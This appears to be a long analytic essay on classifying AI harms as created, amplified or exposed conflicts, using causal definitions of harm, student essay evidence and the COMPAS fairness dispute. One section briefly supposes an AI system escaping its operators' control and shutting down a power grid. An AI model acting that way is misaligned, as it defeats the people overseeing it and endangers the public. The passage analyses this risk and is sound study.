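Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that it is useful. The definition is clearly useful here because it separates whether chatbot A contributed to this theft from whether blocking chatbot A would protect clinics. "He would have got it from another chatbot" may be true, and it matters to the second question, but it does not show that chatbot A played no part in the theft.

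Conversely, an AI system can cause a particular harm without creating or amplifying it. Suppose the man had a printed manual at home and would have used it if no chatbot had existed. Chatbot A still caused the theft in the Halpern–Pearl sense, but AI added nothing to the clinic's loss. The comparison with a world without AI determines how to classify a harm claim, while actual causation matters when somebody asks which company's product was involved.

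### From causing an outcome to harming someone

Causing someone to be worse off than they might have been is not always harming them. A person who decides against giving a friend a set of golf clubs leaves the friend without golf clubs, but few would call that a harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with this by adding a default, the level of wellbeing below which an outcome counts as a harm. Write u(o) for how good an outcome o is for a person, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d for the default. An act harms the person if:

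- **H1:** the actual outcome is below the default, so u(o) < d;
- **H2:** the act, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome o rather than a better outcome o′, so u(o) < u(o′).

"Caused" has the Halpern–Pearl sense here, so a backup chatbot does not excuse the one that helped. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), turns the definition into an amount:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

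If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts.

Suppose a health service answers patients' calls with a chatbot when it could have hired nurses. For one patient, a nurse's advice would be worth 0.9, the chatbot's is worth 0.6, and having nobody to call would be worth 0.4. If the service employed nurses last year and patients reasonably expect them, the default is 0.9 and the harm is min(0.9, 0.9) − 0.6 = 0.3. If there was no helpline last year and nobody was entitled to one, the default is 0.4. The chatbot's advice is better than that, so the harm is max(0, 0.4 − 0.6) = 0. The two cases differ only in the default, since in both the patient received the same advice and the service could have hired nurses.

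Beckers and colleagues make the same point with a waiter who gets no tip. The customer has harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They offer no general rule for choosing the default, d, and regard this flexibility as a strength, since reasonable people disagree about harm. Anyone can get the verdict they want by picking a suitable d, but they have to state their choice openly. In the chatbot case, that choice depends on whether patients are entitled to a nurse, which more measurements of the chatbot's advice would not settle.

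The verdict can also depend on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or hitting the other car, which would have injured Bob far more severely. If the default is that Bob stays unhurt, the car harmed him, but it did not "strictly" harm him, because the only alternative would have been worse. Bob insists that the car could also have alerted him and that he would then have swerved to safety. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that he and the manufacturer disagree about whether he could have avoided the crash, but it can't settle that question.

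### Default actions and two medical treatments

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the default in a different place. They compare what an agent did with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. If action a led to outcome y in circumstances x, and ā is the default action, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

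Here U measures how well off the person is, and the sum covers every outcome y* that might have followed from the default action. Each term is how much better off the person would have been under y*, or zero if they would have been no better off, multiplied by the probability of y* given what actually happened.

In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 20% of patients dead, so comparing death rates in a trial would not distinguish them. But Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients Treatment 2 kills would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1.

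Beckers and colleagues get different rates of harm from the same facts because they compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and use being cured as the default outcome. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, four-fifths would have survived Treatment 2 if the effects of the two are independent, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then be counted as causing no harm.

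That is a strong objection to using the default action as a guide to medical ethics. For sorting claims about AI, though, "no AI system" is usually the right default action, for the same reason that a world without AI is the right baseline. The version by Richens and colleagues fits that purpose better. The version by Beckers and colleagues is better for judging a single case with a backup, where the basic formula of Richens and colleagues inherits the weakness of the but-for test. (Richens and colleagues also offer a more elaborate formula for such cases, which Beckers and colleagues think leaves the analyst too much freedom.)

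Both approaches also show how a system that helps most people can still harm some. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do. It misses one patient's operable tumour, which a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy, which was to use the system.

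### Someone else's free choice

The man who robbed the clinic made his own decision to do it. Hart and Honoré thought that such a decision affects causation, not just blame. In their theory, many conditions are necessary for a harm, but only two kinds count as causes: free, informed and voluntary human acts, and abnormal coincidences. The rest are background. If a later act or coincidence of this kind comes between an earlier one and the harm, the earlier one becomes background too. On this view, the man caused the theft, and chatbot A only enabled it.

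The law often follows Hart and Honoré's two principles, abnormality and choice. Suppose a bomber lights a fuse beside a prison wall and leaves. The fuse goes out, a passing stranger relights it for fun, and the explosion kills a guard behind the wall. Under standard doctrine, the bomber did not legally cause the guard's death. People seem to judge causation in the same way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, reviews psychological experiments and finds that they support both principles.

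The maker of a tool can still count as a cause of harm when the user's choice was not fully free or informed, or was not really their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later act breaks the causal chain only if the person is a responsible adult acting without coercion, does wrong intentionally or at least recklessly, and did not get the motive from the earlier party. The thief meets all of these conditions. A young child who follows a chatbot's dangerous suggestion does not, and neither does an adult whom a chatbot has talked into a crime. A patient who takes the wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it has not made an informed choice. A bank clerk who carelessly approves an AI system's mistake is only negligent, which is not enough to break the chain.

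Honoré notes in *Causation in the Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) that the law often holds people responsible for advising, encouraging or helping others to do harm, or for giving them the opportunity. Under a rival theory, responsibility depends on whether the earlier conduct increased the risk of that type of harm. Suppose someone wrongly blocks a footpath, and a walker has to take a dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips and drowns, the obstruction created that risk. If a stranger pushes the walker in, the answer depends on whether being pushed counts as the same risk as falling.

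This theory suits safeguards on AI systems better than Hart and Honoré's does. A company that trains a chatbot to refuse requests for hacking instructions does so because some users are thieves. If the safeguard fails through carelessness, it would be odd for the company to plead that a thief made a free choice, since the safeguard was meant to protect against such choices. Critics of Hart and Honoré go further and say that courts should stop asking whether a free choice broke the causal chain and ask directly who ought to bear the risk.

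The user's free choice makes no difference to whether AI created or amplified a harm. If chatbots led to 50 more break-ins a year, they amplified the harm even if every burglar acted freely. The choice matters later, when people decide whether to restrain the burglars, the chatbots or both.

### Recognising amplification

Amplification shows up as a change in what an existing harm costs to commit, its scale, its speed or who commits it. In the grandchild phone scam, an investigator could look for a lower cost per call to the criminal, more calls, less time between choosing a victim and taking the money, or convictions of people with no technical training. These signs show how AI might amplify a harm, often before losses rise, but they do not establish that anyone is worse off. Calls may double while banks block the extra payments, or criminals may switch from an older trick to voice cloning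 and take the same total.

With an amplified harm, it is often impossible to tell which victims AI is responsible for. In the invented figures used earlier, voice cloning raised the number of victims from 2,000 to 2,600 a year, but nobody can identify the additional 600. We can still calculate the probability of necessity, which Richens and colleagues use in their work on harm. This is the chance that a harm would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. If everyone who would have fallen for the old trick also falls for the new one, that chance is 600 ÷ 2,600, or about 23%, for a victim about whom nothing else is known.

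For any one victim, then, the loss would more likely than not have happened anyway, even though AI caused 600 losses. The physiologist Johannes von Kries proposed a theory in 1886 that handles this better than the but-for test, and German civil courts long followed it. Under this theory, something counts as a cause only if it significantly raised the probability of the harm.

Whether AI made a harm happen sooner needs a separate test, because the yearly count of harms may not change. The law generally treats making a harm happen sooner as causing it. For example, someone who burns down a house has caused its destruction, even if another fire would have reached it an hour later.

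### Loss of control as the limiting case

The danger that people lose control of an AI system is at the far end of the scale. Koessler and colleagues list it among the risks to public safety, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without AI the risk would be zero, so all of it is marginal, the probability of necessity is 100%, and the harm counts as created under the but-for test.

The result depends on how the harm is described. "An AI system shuts down a national power grid against its operators' wishes" has a baseline of zero because it can't happen without AI. "People die in a long power cut" has a higher baseline because power cuts also have other causes. The backup problem also applies here. If one company's system escapes control a week before another's would have, the second system doesn't excuse the first company, and the harm still counts as one AI caused. There may also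 be no later human choice, like the thief's, that could break the chain of causation, because the last free human decisions may be those of the people who built the system and put it to use.

When the baseline is zero, the harm is easy to classify, but its probability is unknown. Analysts have no past catastrophes of this kind to estimate it from, so they have to rely on experiments with the separate steps and on expert judgement.

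### Evidence, from strongest to weakest

A randomised trial is usually the strongest evidence of how much harm AI does in general. Researchers choose at random who gets the AI system, so on average the groups don't differ in any other way. Contractor and Reyes used this method with student essays, and other researchers have used it to measure how much AI helps novices with biology. But trials tend to be short and artificial, and no ethics board would let researchers give voice-cloning software to randomly chosen criminals. Trials also measure average results. As the two medical treatments show, two policies can have the same average result even though only one kills people who would otherwise have lived.

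In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control expose some people to AI and not others. Suppose voice-cloning software worked in English a year before it worked in Polish, and in that year grandchild scams rose by 40% in Britain and 10% in Poland. The difference of 30 percentage points is an estimate of voice cloning's effect. The estimate depends on the assumption that scams would otherwise have changed at the same rate in both countries, which a researcher can partly check by looking at earlier years. Chirikov's comparison of courses and the comparison of word problems with graph problems on ALEKS are both natural experiments.

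A trend on its own is much weaker evidence, because many things change at once. For example, A grades at Harvard were already rising before 2022, so a chart that began that year would make it look as if chatbots had started the rise. A trend is more persuasive if it changes sharply when the AI system is introduced and no other explanation fits the timing.

An anecdote shows that something can happen, which is useful if people have called it impossible. But it doesn't show how often that happens, and the stories newspapers report are rarely typical.

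This order applies to general claims. Halpern separates statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer" from statements about why one smoker fell ill, and the two need different evidence. An investigator trying to find out whether chatbot A helped the man rob the clinic would learn more from his chat logs than from a trial with 10,000 volunteers.

### The essay example

Suppose a student has a chatbot write her homework and gets an A. Under the but-for test, no single company caused the grade, because another chatbot could have written the homework equally well. Chatbots as a group were a but-for cause, unless she would have copied the essay or paid for it anyway. She chose to hand it in, so in Hart and Honoré's terms she caused the unearned grade and the chatbot's maker enabled it. Neither point affects the number of unearned A's, for which the best evidence is Chirikov's natural experiment.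 If chatbots account for the whole 30% rise in the share of A's, and kept nobody from getting an A, then about 23% of the A's in courses heavy in writing and coding would not have been A's without them (0.3 ÷ 1.3). On this evidence AI amplified the problem of unearned grades. The harm to honest classmates is less certain. Calling it a harm assumes that an A would by default have kept its 2022 value, and it requires employers to have noticed the change, which grade records cannot show.

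## Testing whether the dispute is about values

Two teachers can agree on how many A grades chatbots added and still disagree about whether to let students use chatbots to write essays. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the teachers want different things from an essay. Three tests help separate this kind of disagreement from a dispute about harm. Each builds on an existing argument, and each can mislead.

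### If the system worked perfectly

To apply the flawless-system test, a critic imagines that the AI works exactly as intended and that nobody misuses it, then checks whether the objection remains. If it disappears, the objection was about errors or abuse, and better engineering or enforcement could resolve it. If it remains, fixing the product will not satisfy the critic.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that several commercial face-analysis systems were less accurate on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM responded by making theirs more accurate. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas et al., 2020) contrasts this with the position of the technologist Nabil Hassein, who objected to police use of facial recognition however accurate it became. It also quotes the surveillance scholar Kevin Haggerty on earlier campaigners against CCTV, who had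 argued that the cameras did not work. Haggerty thought this argument encouraged ever more capable cameras, and wondered whether the critics would have been "thrilled" if the cameras had worked.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a state that succeeds in reducing economic inequality by using AI to adjust taxes. Some citizens would still object because the system pursues one political value and leaves out the rest, and because it overrides their own sense of what they owe each other. Audits help when a system fails to work as advertised, but they do little for people who object to one that works "too well".

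The test misleads when an AI causes harm by working well. A chatbot that writes flawless essays leaves its users with even less practice than one that writes bad ones, so the complaint about lost practice still applies. But people in this dispute disagree about whether chatbots make students learn less, which researchers can measure, and hardly anyone wants that outcome.

### If everyone agreed on the facts

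The settled-facts test deals with that case. If the two sides would stop disagreeing once they agreed on all the facts, research can end the argument.

Contractor and Reyes found a disagreement that facts could reduce. At the end of their experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, while students with AI access guessed 3.0. In the October 2026 version of the paper, the measured effect was 3.9 points. If a student from each group argued about allowing AI in class, they would partly be disagreeing about how much it raises test scores.

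Some disputes continue even when the studies' estimates are similar. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, used the records of 138,386 University of Michigan students to test whether grades rose faster after ChatGPT's release in courses that rely on take-home work. They found no robust effect and ruled out an average one above 0.11 points on a four-point scale, less than half the step from a B- to a B. Chirikov's Texas study and an Israeli study by Hausman and colleagues did find rises, but on a common scale most of the Michigan estimates do not differ from theirs to a statistically significant degree. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues say the three studies "agree more on magnitudes than on interpretation". They think effects this small do not yet erode the value of grades as a signal, while the other two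 studies emphasise that erosion. Part of this disagreement is factual, about what employers infer from an A, and the rest is about how much unearned credit a university should tolerate.

The settled-facts test can miss a conflict that people have agreed to leave alone. The economist Diane Coyle gives an example in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020). People who think the justice system exists to punish and people who think it exists to rehabilitate can support the same sentencing guidelines. Asking them only about the guidelines would not reveal their disagreement about the system's purpose.

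The test can also suggest a conflict of values where there is only a conflict of interests. A company and the employee it lays off may agree on every fact, and even on what would be fair, and still want different outcomes. Another problem is that nobody has all the facts, so each side can claim that the missing ones would favour it. It helps to ask both sides, before a study begins, which result would change their minds.

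### Whether the argument came first

An exposed conflict has to be older than the AI system, so the remaining test is to check the historical record. For essays, the record goes back at least fifty years before ChatGPT. In 1972 the Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Donald Murray told a convention of English teachers to teach writing as a process, not a product. In his paper, reprinted in *Cross-talk in comp theory* (Villanueva and Arola, 2011), Murray complained that teachers trained on literature were dissecting students' finished pages, and that this did not help anyone write better. He wanted students to find their own subjects and write as many ungraded drafts as they needed. In 1977 the writing researcher Janet Emig argued that writing is a unique way of learning, different from talking, listening or reading.

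People have also argued against essays. LaFrance's *Rethinking the Research Paper* describes the furor in December 2013 when Slate columnist Rebecca Schuman wrote that the essay in required college courses was a failure, and that students hate writing essays and professors hate grading them.

A dispute's long history shows that AI did not start it, but AI may still have made the harm worse. In Finland, prisoners labelled business articles to train an AI system, and the scholar Lilly Irani saw "really old forms of labor exploitation" in the practice. Abebe and colleagues agree that exploitative work existed long before computing, but they think computing makes it worse. Moderating online content, for example, means viewing violent images at a speed and scale that seem likely to produce bad working conditions.

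A lack of recorded disagreement can also be misleading, because people often avoid stating a disagreement while a vague rule lets them work together. When an AI system makes them state it, the system appears to have started the dispute.

### How software brings conflicts into the open

Coyle and Weller (2020), in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that machine-learning systems need explicit objectives, and that writing these down may expose trade-offs that policy had left vague. Coyle's Brookings essay gives the example of emergency business loans during the pandemic. A government can set rules for these loans without deciding whether it mainly wants to save jobs or to get its money back. But somebody has to choose one aim or give each a weight before the decisions can be automated.

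Abebe and colleagues describe two reasonable goals for a programme of subsidies to poor households, and report that switching from one goal to the other can exactly reverse the ranking of households. As an invented example, suppose a council can afford one subsidy. It would cut Family A's chance of losing its home from 90% to 80%, or Family B's from 50% to 10%.

| Who gets the subsidy | Expected number of families losing their homes | Risk for the worst-off family |
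|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 80% |
| Family B | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 90% |

The council should help B if it wants as few families as possible to lose their homes, but A if it wants to protect the worst-off family. A caseworker told to help "those in need" could have worked for years without noticing the difference between these goals.

Coyle's main case is the algorithm that set school grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, after the pandemic stopped the exams. It was a statistical formula, not a learning system, but it also needed a precise aim. Teachers sent in predicted grades and ranked their pupils. The algorithm lowered many thousands of these grades because it gave most weight to each school's past results, and top pupils at schools with poor records missed the grades they needed for university. It left out small classes, which had too few pupils for the calculation, so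 affluent private schools with small classes avoided the downgrades. After a few days of uproar, the government gave everyone the grades their teachers had predicted.

The government had wanted to prevent grade inflation. Coyle points out that keeping grades level school by school was bound to be unfair to pupils who had outperformed their school, and that statisticians might have warned of this if the government had announced its aim beforehand. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues more generally that people have to negotiate what counts as "better" before AI can optimise anything, and that it is therefore circular to expect AI to settle the political question for them.

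Chatbots fit this account less well, because nobody gives a chatbot a formula for fairness. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that what counts as "fair", "safe" or "honest" varies with context, and that developers who write down principles still have to interpret them and decide which take priority. A chatbot more often exposes a conflict by doing a task so easily that people have to explain why they wanted a person to do it.

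Before chatbots, a university could set an essay without saying whether it wanted to know what a student could do alone or what the student could produce with the available tools. Ansari (2026) wants universities to decide first what an assessment is meant to establish about a student. A supervised exam can show the former, and an open assignment can show the latter. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* reviews 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British and some from publishers. Only four ban AI by default, while 31 define named categories of use.

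### Four roles for computing

Abebe and colleagues describe four ways in which computing research can contribute to social change. Only some of them involve a conflict of values.

Computing serves as a *diagnostic* when researchers use it to measure a problem. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, compared error rates by sex and skin tone. Such a study usually documents a harm.

Computing acts as a *formalizer* when it makes people define what they want, as in the subsidy example. American courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Some of these tools count any missed court date as a risk, even one missed for lack of transport, although the legal concern is that defendants will flee or commit violence. Someone chose that definition of risk, and other people can now contest it.

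Computing acts as a *rebuttal* when it shows what technology cannot do. A group of experts told US immigration officials that no software could reliably judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society", and the government later dropped the plan. Other researchers have proved that some definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

The fourth role is *synecdoche*, in which a part stands for the whole, as when "hired hands" means workers. Here an AI system stands for a much larger social problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* describes a disastrous attempt to automate welfare decisions in Indiana, a system that ranks homeless people for scarce housing in Los Angeles, and a model in Pennsylvania that predicts child abuse and singles out poor families for scrutiny. Eubanks's main concern is poverty, and she calls such tools "more evolution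 than revolution". Abebe and colleagues think the book got more attention as a book about technology than it would have as a book about inequality. The legal scholar Jack Balkin recommended studying new technologies this way, by looking for what they draw attention to that people had barely noticed before.

Software is also a convenient scapegoat, so people may attack a program without challenging the policy behind it. Los Angeles could replace its ranking system and still have too few beds. Sebastian Benthall, a critic of AI ethics research, called its focus on engineers and technology companies a "moral smokescreen". But the Los Angeles system helped inform a city report on homelessness in 2016, and more money for low-income housing followed.

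AI may expose a harm, a conflict or both. The housing shortage in Los Angeles is an old harm, since few people defend homelessness. It also involves a conflict of values over how much the public should pay to end it.

### When exposure does damage

Exposing a conflict is itself an effect of the software, even though the disagreement was already there, and it can leave people worse off in several ways. The term "exposed conflict" can obscure this by suggesting that the software did nothing.

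Automation can break a compromise. Coyle writes that compromises work by "politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions", and Abebe and colleagues note that legislators often word laws broadly because no majority could agree on more specific wording. If automating a benefit forces its supporters to choose one aim, their coalition may split, and people who depended on the benefit may lose it.

AI can also shift power between the sides. Suppose a city has argued for decades about how closely the police should watch its residents, and the cost of officers' time has kept surveillance low. Cheap facial recognition could give one side most of what it wanted before anyone votes on it. People who set a system's objective also gain power, and so do people whose goals are easy to measure. In the imagined tax system, the software serves citizens who care about equality but not those who care about something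 else.

Stating a value in code can also change what people mean by it. If an employer selects one protected group at less than 80% of the rate of another, American employment regulators treat that as strong evidence of discrimination. They meant this as a guideline for spotting problems, but according to Abebe and colleagues, some practitioners now enforce it as a strict target and neglect other kinds of discrimination.

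A good reply is that vague rules also harm people. A social worker who must act in the "best interests of the child" makes choices that outsiders cannot easily inspect and that personal bias may affect. Mökander and Schroeder worry about optimisation, but they think that when governments have to state their aims, the public can scrutinise and debate them. Coyle accepts that this could eventually be healthy for democracy, but thinks it naive to expect it to resolve conflicts where people distrust the police or the welfare office.

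Exposing a conflict is sometimes harmful and sometimes overdue, and an investigator can use the earlier steps of the procedure to separate the cases. An exposed conflict is also an amplified harm if the investigator can name people whom the exposure left worse off, and show that they already suffered this kind of harm under the old compromise and that the AI system made it worse. If nobody suffered it before, it is a created harm. Having to argue in public about an uncomfortable subject is not enough to count as harm.

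The British exam grades meet this standard. Pupils at poorly performing schools were already at a disadvantage, but in a normal year they could sit the exam and beat their school's record, and the algorithm took that chance away. The government removed most of the harm within days by restoring the teachers' grades, but the conflict between keeping grades consistent from year to year and being fair to individual pupils remained.

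### Objections that name no victim

Some objections fail at the first step because they don't identify anyone who is worse off. "Handing in a chatbot's essay is dishonest" might be true even if the student learned the material and no classmate lost anything. In such cases it is useful to distinguish harms from wrongs, as Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) do in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, they define a harm as a setback to someone's interests and a wrong as unjust treatment.

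Wronging someone is different from harming them, and either can happen without the other. In one example, a company's hiring algorithm rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a legally protected group. The applicant dislikes the company, would have turned the job down, and happily accepts one elsewhere. The company has wronged the applicant but not necessarily harmed them. A company that makes a justified layoff may badly harm the employee without wronging them.

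Diberardino and colleagues argue that a wrong brings stronger duties than a harm, and that a system should not exist if its designers can expect it to wrong people. An earthquake can only harm people, but a careless builder can also wrong them. A grading algorithm is presumably like the earthquake, so a claim of wrongdoing has to name the people who built or used it.

Feinberg thought few wrongs are entirely harmless, so looking again for a victim is worthwhile. One hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were, and so gave Black patients too little extra help. Diberardino and colleagues think it also wronged white patients by treating them unjustly, but only Black patients suffered for it. If no victim turns up, a baseline and a causal test have nothing to measure, so the objection should go straight to the tests for a conflict of values. People often disagree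 about whether someone was treated unjustly because they disagree about what people owe each other.

### The verdict on essays

Chirikov's results suggested that AI had clearly amplified the problem of unearned grades. The Michigan study suggests that the effect on average grades is small, at least at some universities, perhaps because instructors there were already moving weight away from take-home work. But averages can miss unearned grades, because a student who would have earned a B and instead hands in a chatbot's B work doesn't change the average. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 British undergraduates, and 12% said they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 8% in the 2025 survey and 3% in 2024, though some of them may have had permission.

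There is weaker evidence of harm to honest classmates. At Michigan, students' pre-college test scores predicted their grades about as well after ChatGPT's release as before it, even in the courses most open to AI.

For lost practice, the verdict depends on how students use the chatbot. Only 9% of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, roughly seven people, relied on the chatbot purely to do the work for them, so their lost advantage is weak evidence by itself. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites supporting evidence from a much larger study by Strömberg and colleagues, in which 26,811 Chinese secondary students got higher homework scores but lower closed-book exam scores after adopting AI. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored the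 same as them.

False suspicion remains a problem. Ansari cites research showing that detection software often misclassifies the writing of non-native English speakers, and in the British survey the risk of an accusation was still among the most common reasons for avoiding AI. The same students also disagreed about which uses of AI are acceptable in assessed work. At most two-thirds of them approved of any given use, even having AI explain a concept.

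| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students get credit for work a chatbot did | Amplified harm | Students copied and hired ghostwriters before, but chatbots make this cheap and easy |
| Honest classmates' grades are worth less | Not shown | Grades at Michigan still sort students much as before |
| Students who hand over the writing learn less | Amplified harm | Copying always cost students practice, and more of them can now avoid the work |
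| Students who use a chatbot as a tutor learn less | Not supported | In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, they did better than students without AI |
| Teachers wrongly suspect honest students of using a chatbot | Created harm | Nobody could face this suspicion before chatbots |
| Using a chatbot defeats the purpose of an essay | Exposed conflict | The objection survives a perfect chatbot and agreed facts, and the dispute over purpose dates back to at least 1972 |
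| Handing in a chatbot's essay is dishonest even if nobody loses by it | Possible wrong, no harm | It depends on what the teacher allowed and what the student disclosed |

The conflict over purpose may also become a harm. For decades the same assignment suited both sides. Even Murray, who wanted drafts left ungraded, accepted a grade for the finished piece, because a student usually had to go through the process to produce it. Students can now use a chatbot to produce the piece without going through that process. In the British survey, 65% of students said assessment had changed significantly in response to AI. Where timed exams have replaced essays, students lose practice in redrafting, even if they have never used a chatbot. Researchers could measure that loss by comparing the later writing of students whose departments dropped essays with that of students whose departments kept them.

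## Bias in automated decisions

Software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or bail can treat people unfairly for several reasons. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems by its origin. *Preexisting* bias comes from society, as when a bank that has long avoided one neighbourhood trains its software on its past loans. *Technical* bias comes from the limits of the machine or a flaw in its design. For example, when a booking system fits only a few flights on its first screen, airlines listed on later screens lose some customers. *Emergent* bias appears once people use the system, often for a purpose its designers did not intend.

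The origin of a bias gives a first guess at whether AI created the harm. Preexisting bias is part of the baseline, so software that copies it adds harm only if it makes the bias worse or spreads it further. Technical and emergent biases are more likely to be created harms, but a design flaw that worsens an old inequality is an amplified harm. Friedman and Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it discriminated systematically and unfairly, so their scheme does not cover cases where people disagree about what is unfair. The most famous dispute over a biased algorithm is largely a disagreement of this kind.

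### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as Equivant. The software scores each defendant from 1 to 10, using criminal records and a questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether a parent ever went to prison, but does not ask about race. Many accounts say the risk score is based on 137 questions, but Northpointe's *Official Response to Science Advances* explains that most of them assess a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk.

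ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* examined the risk scores that software had given more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The software was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. Among those who did not reoffend, it had labeled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants lower risk.

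Northpointe analysed the same data and, in its *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the charge of racial bias. It argued that the right question was whether a high-risk label meant the same likelihood of reoffending for defendants of both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that it approximately did. Among defendants who scored above 4, ProPublica's cut-off, 59.1% of white defendants reoffended, as did a similar share of Black defendants.

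ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled high risk, and Northpointe measured how many of the people labeled high risk reoffended. A defendant who has given up crime will care about the first figure, because it is the chance that the software will wrongly label them high risk, while a judge will care about the second because it measures how far to trust the label.

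### Why both kinds of fairness cannot hold

The conflict follows from arithmetic. For any group of defendants, four quantities matter:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have the label anyway.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who do not have the label.

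In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the software correctly labels Np(1 − FNR) of them. The other N(1 − p) do not reoffend, and the software wrongly labels N(1 − p) × FPR of them. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

N(1 − p) × FPR = Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives the identity that Chouldechova used:

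FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the labels are equally reliable for two groups, with a PPV of 0.6, and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in each, with an FNR of 0.35. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 50% and 40%.

Group A: FPR = 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 43%

Group B: FPR = 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 29%

With 1,200 people in each group, the counts are:

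| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 390 | 312 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 260 | 208 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 390 of 650 (60%) | 312 of 520 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders with the label | 260 of 600 (43%) | 208 of 720 (29%) |

A person in Group A who will never reoffend is one and a half times as likely to get the label as a person in Group B who won't either, even though the software treats a given score the same way in both groups. If the label adds a year to a sentence, non-reoffenders in Group A serve on average 1.7 months more than those in Group B (12 months × the 0.144 difference in their labeling rates).

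In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The gap in false positive rates was wider than in the example because the software also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. Under the identity, the false positive rate is proportional to the share of reoffenders the software catches (1 − FNR). If the software had missed 47.7% of Black reoffenders, as it did with white reoffenders, and its labels had stayed just as reliable, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 33% instead of 44.9%, still well above the 23.5% for white defendants.

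A court must accept at least one of these inequalities, but it can choose which. It could equalise false positives and keep the labels equally reliable if it let more reoffenders from one group go unflagged. In the example, the miss rate for Group A would have to rise from 35% to 57%. Chouldechova calculated from the Broward data that it would have to reach about 70% for Black defendants, a large loss of accuracy. She thought it preferable, in at least some cases, to let the reliability of the labels differ, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each race. A Black defendant would then need a higher score than a white defendant to count as high risk, which some people would see as correcting an injustice and others as racial discrimination.

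Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, not just high or low labels. Suppose that in each group, 15% of the people with a score of 15% reoffend, and so on for every other score. Suppose also that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-reoffenders. These conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, by one of the theorem's co-authors, points out that the same limit applies to human judges who estimate risk without a computer.

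### Where the conflict ends

By the settled-facts test, the dispute over the gap in false positives is clearly a conflict that AI exposed, because both sides analysed the same records and still disagreed about which comparison mattered. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, explains that people can share an abstract idea of fairness but disagree about what it requires in practice, so more data may not help.

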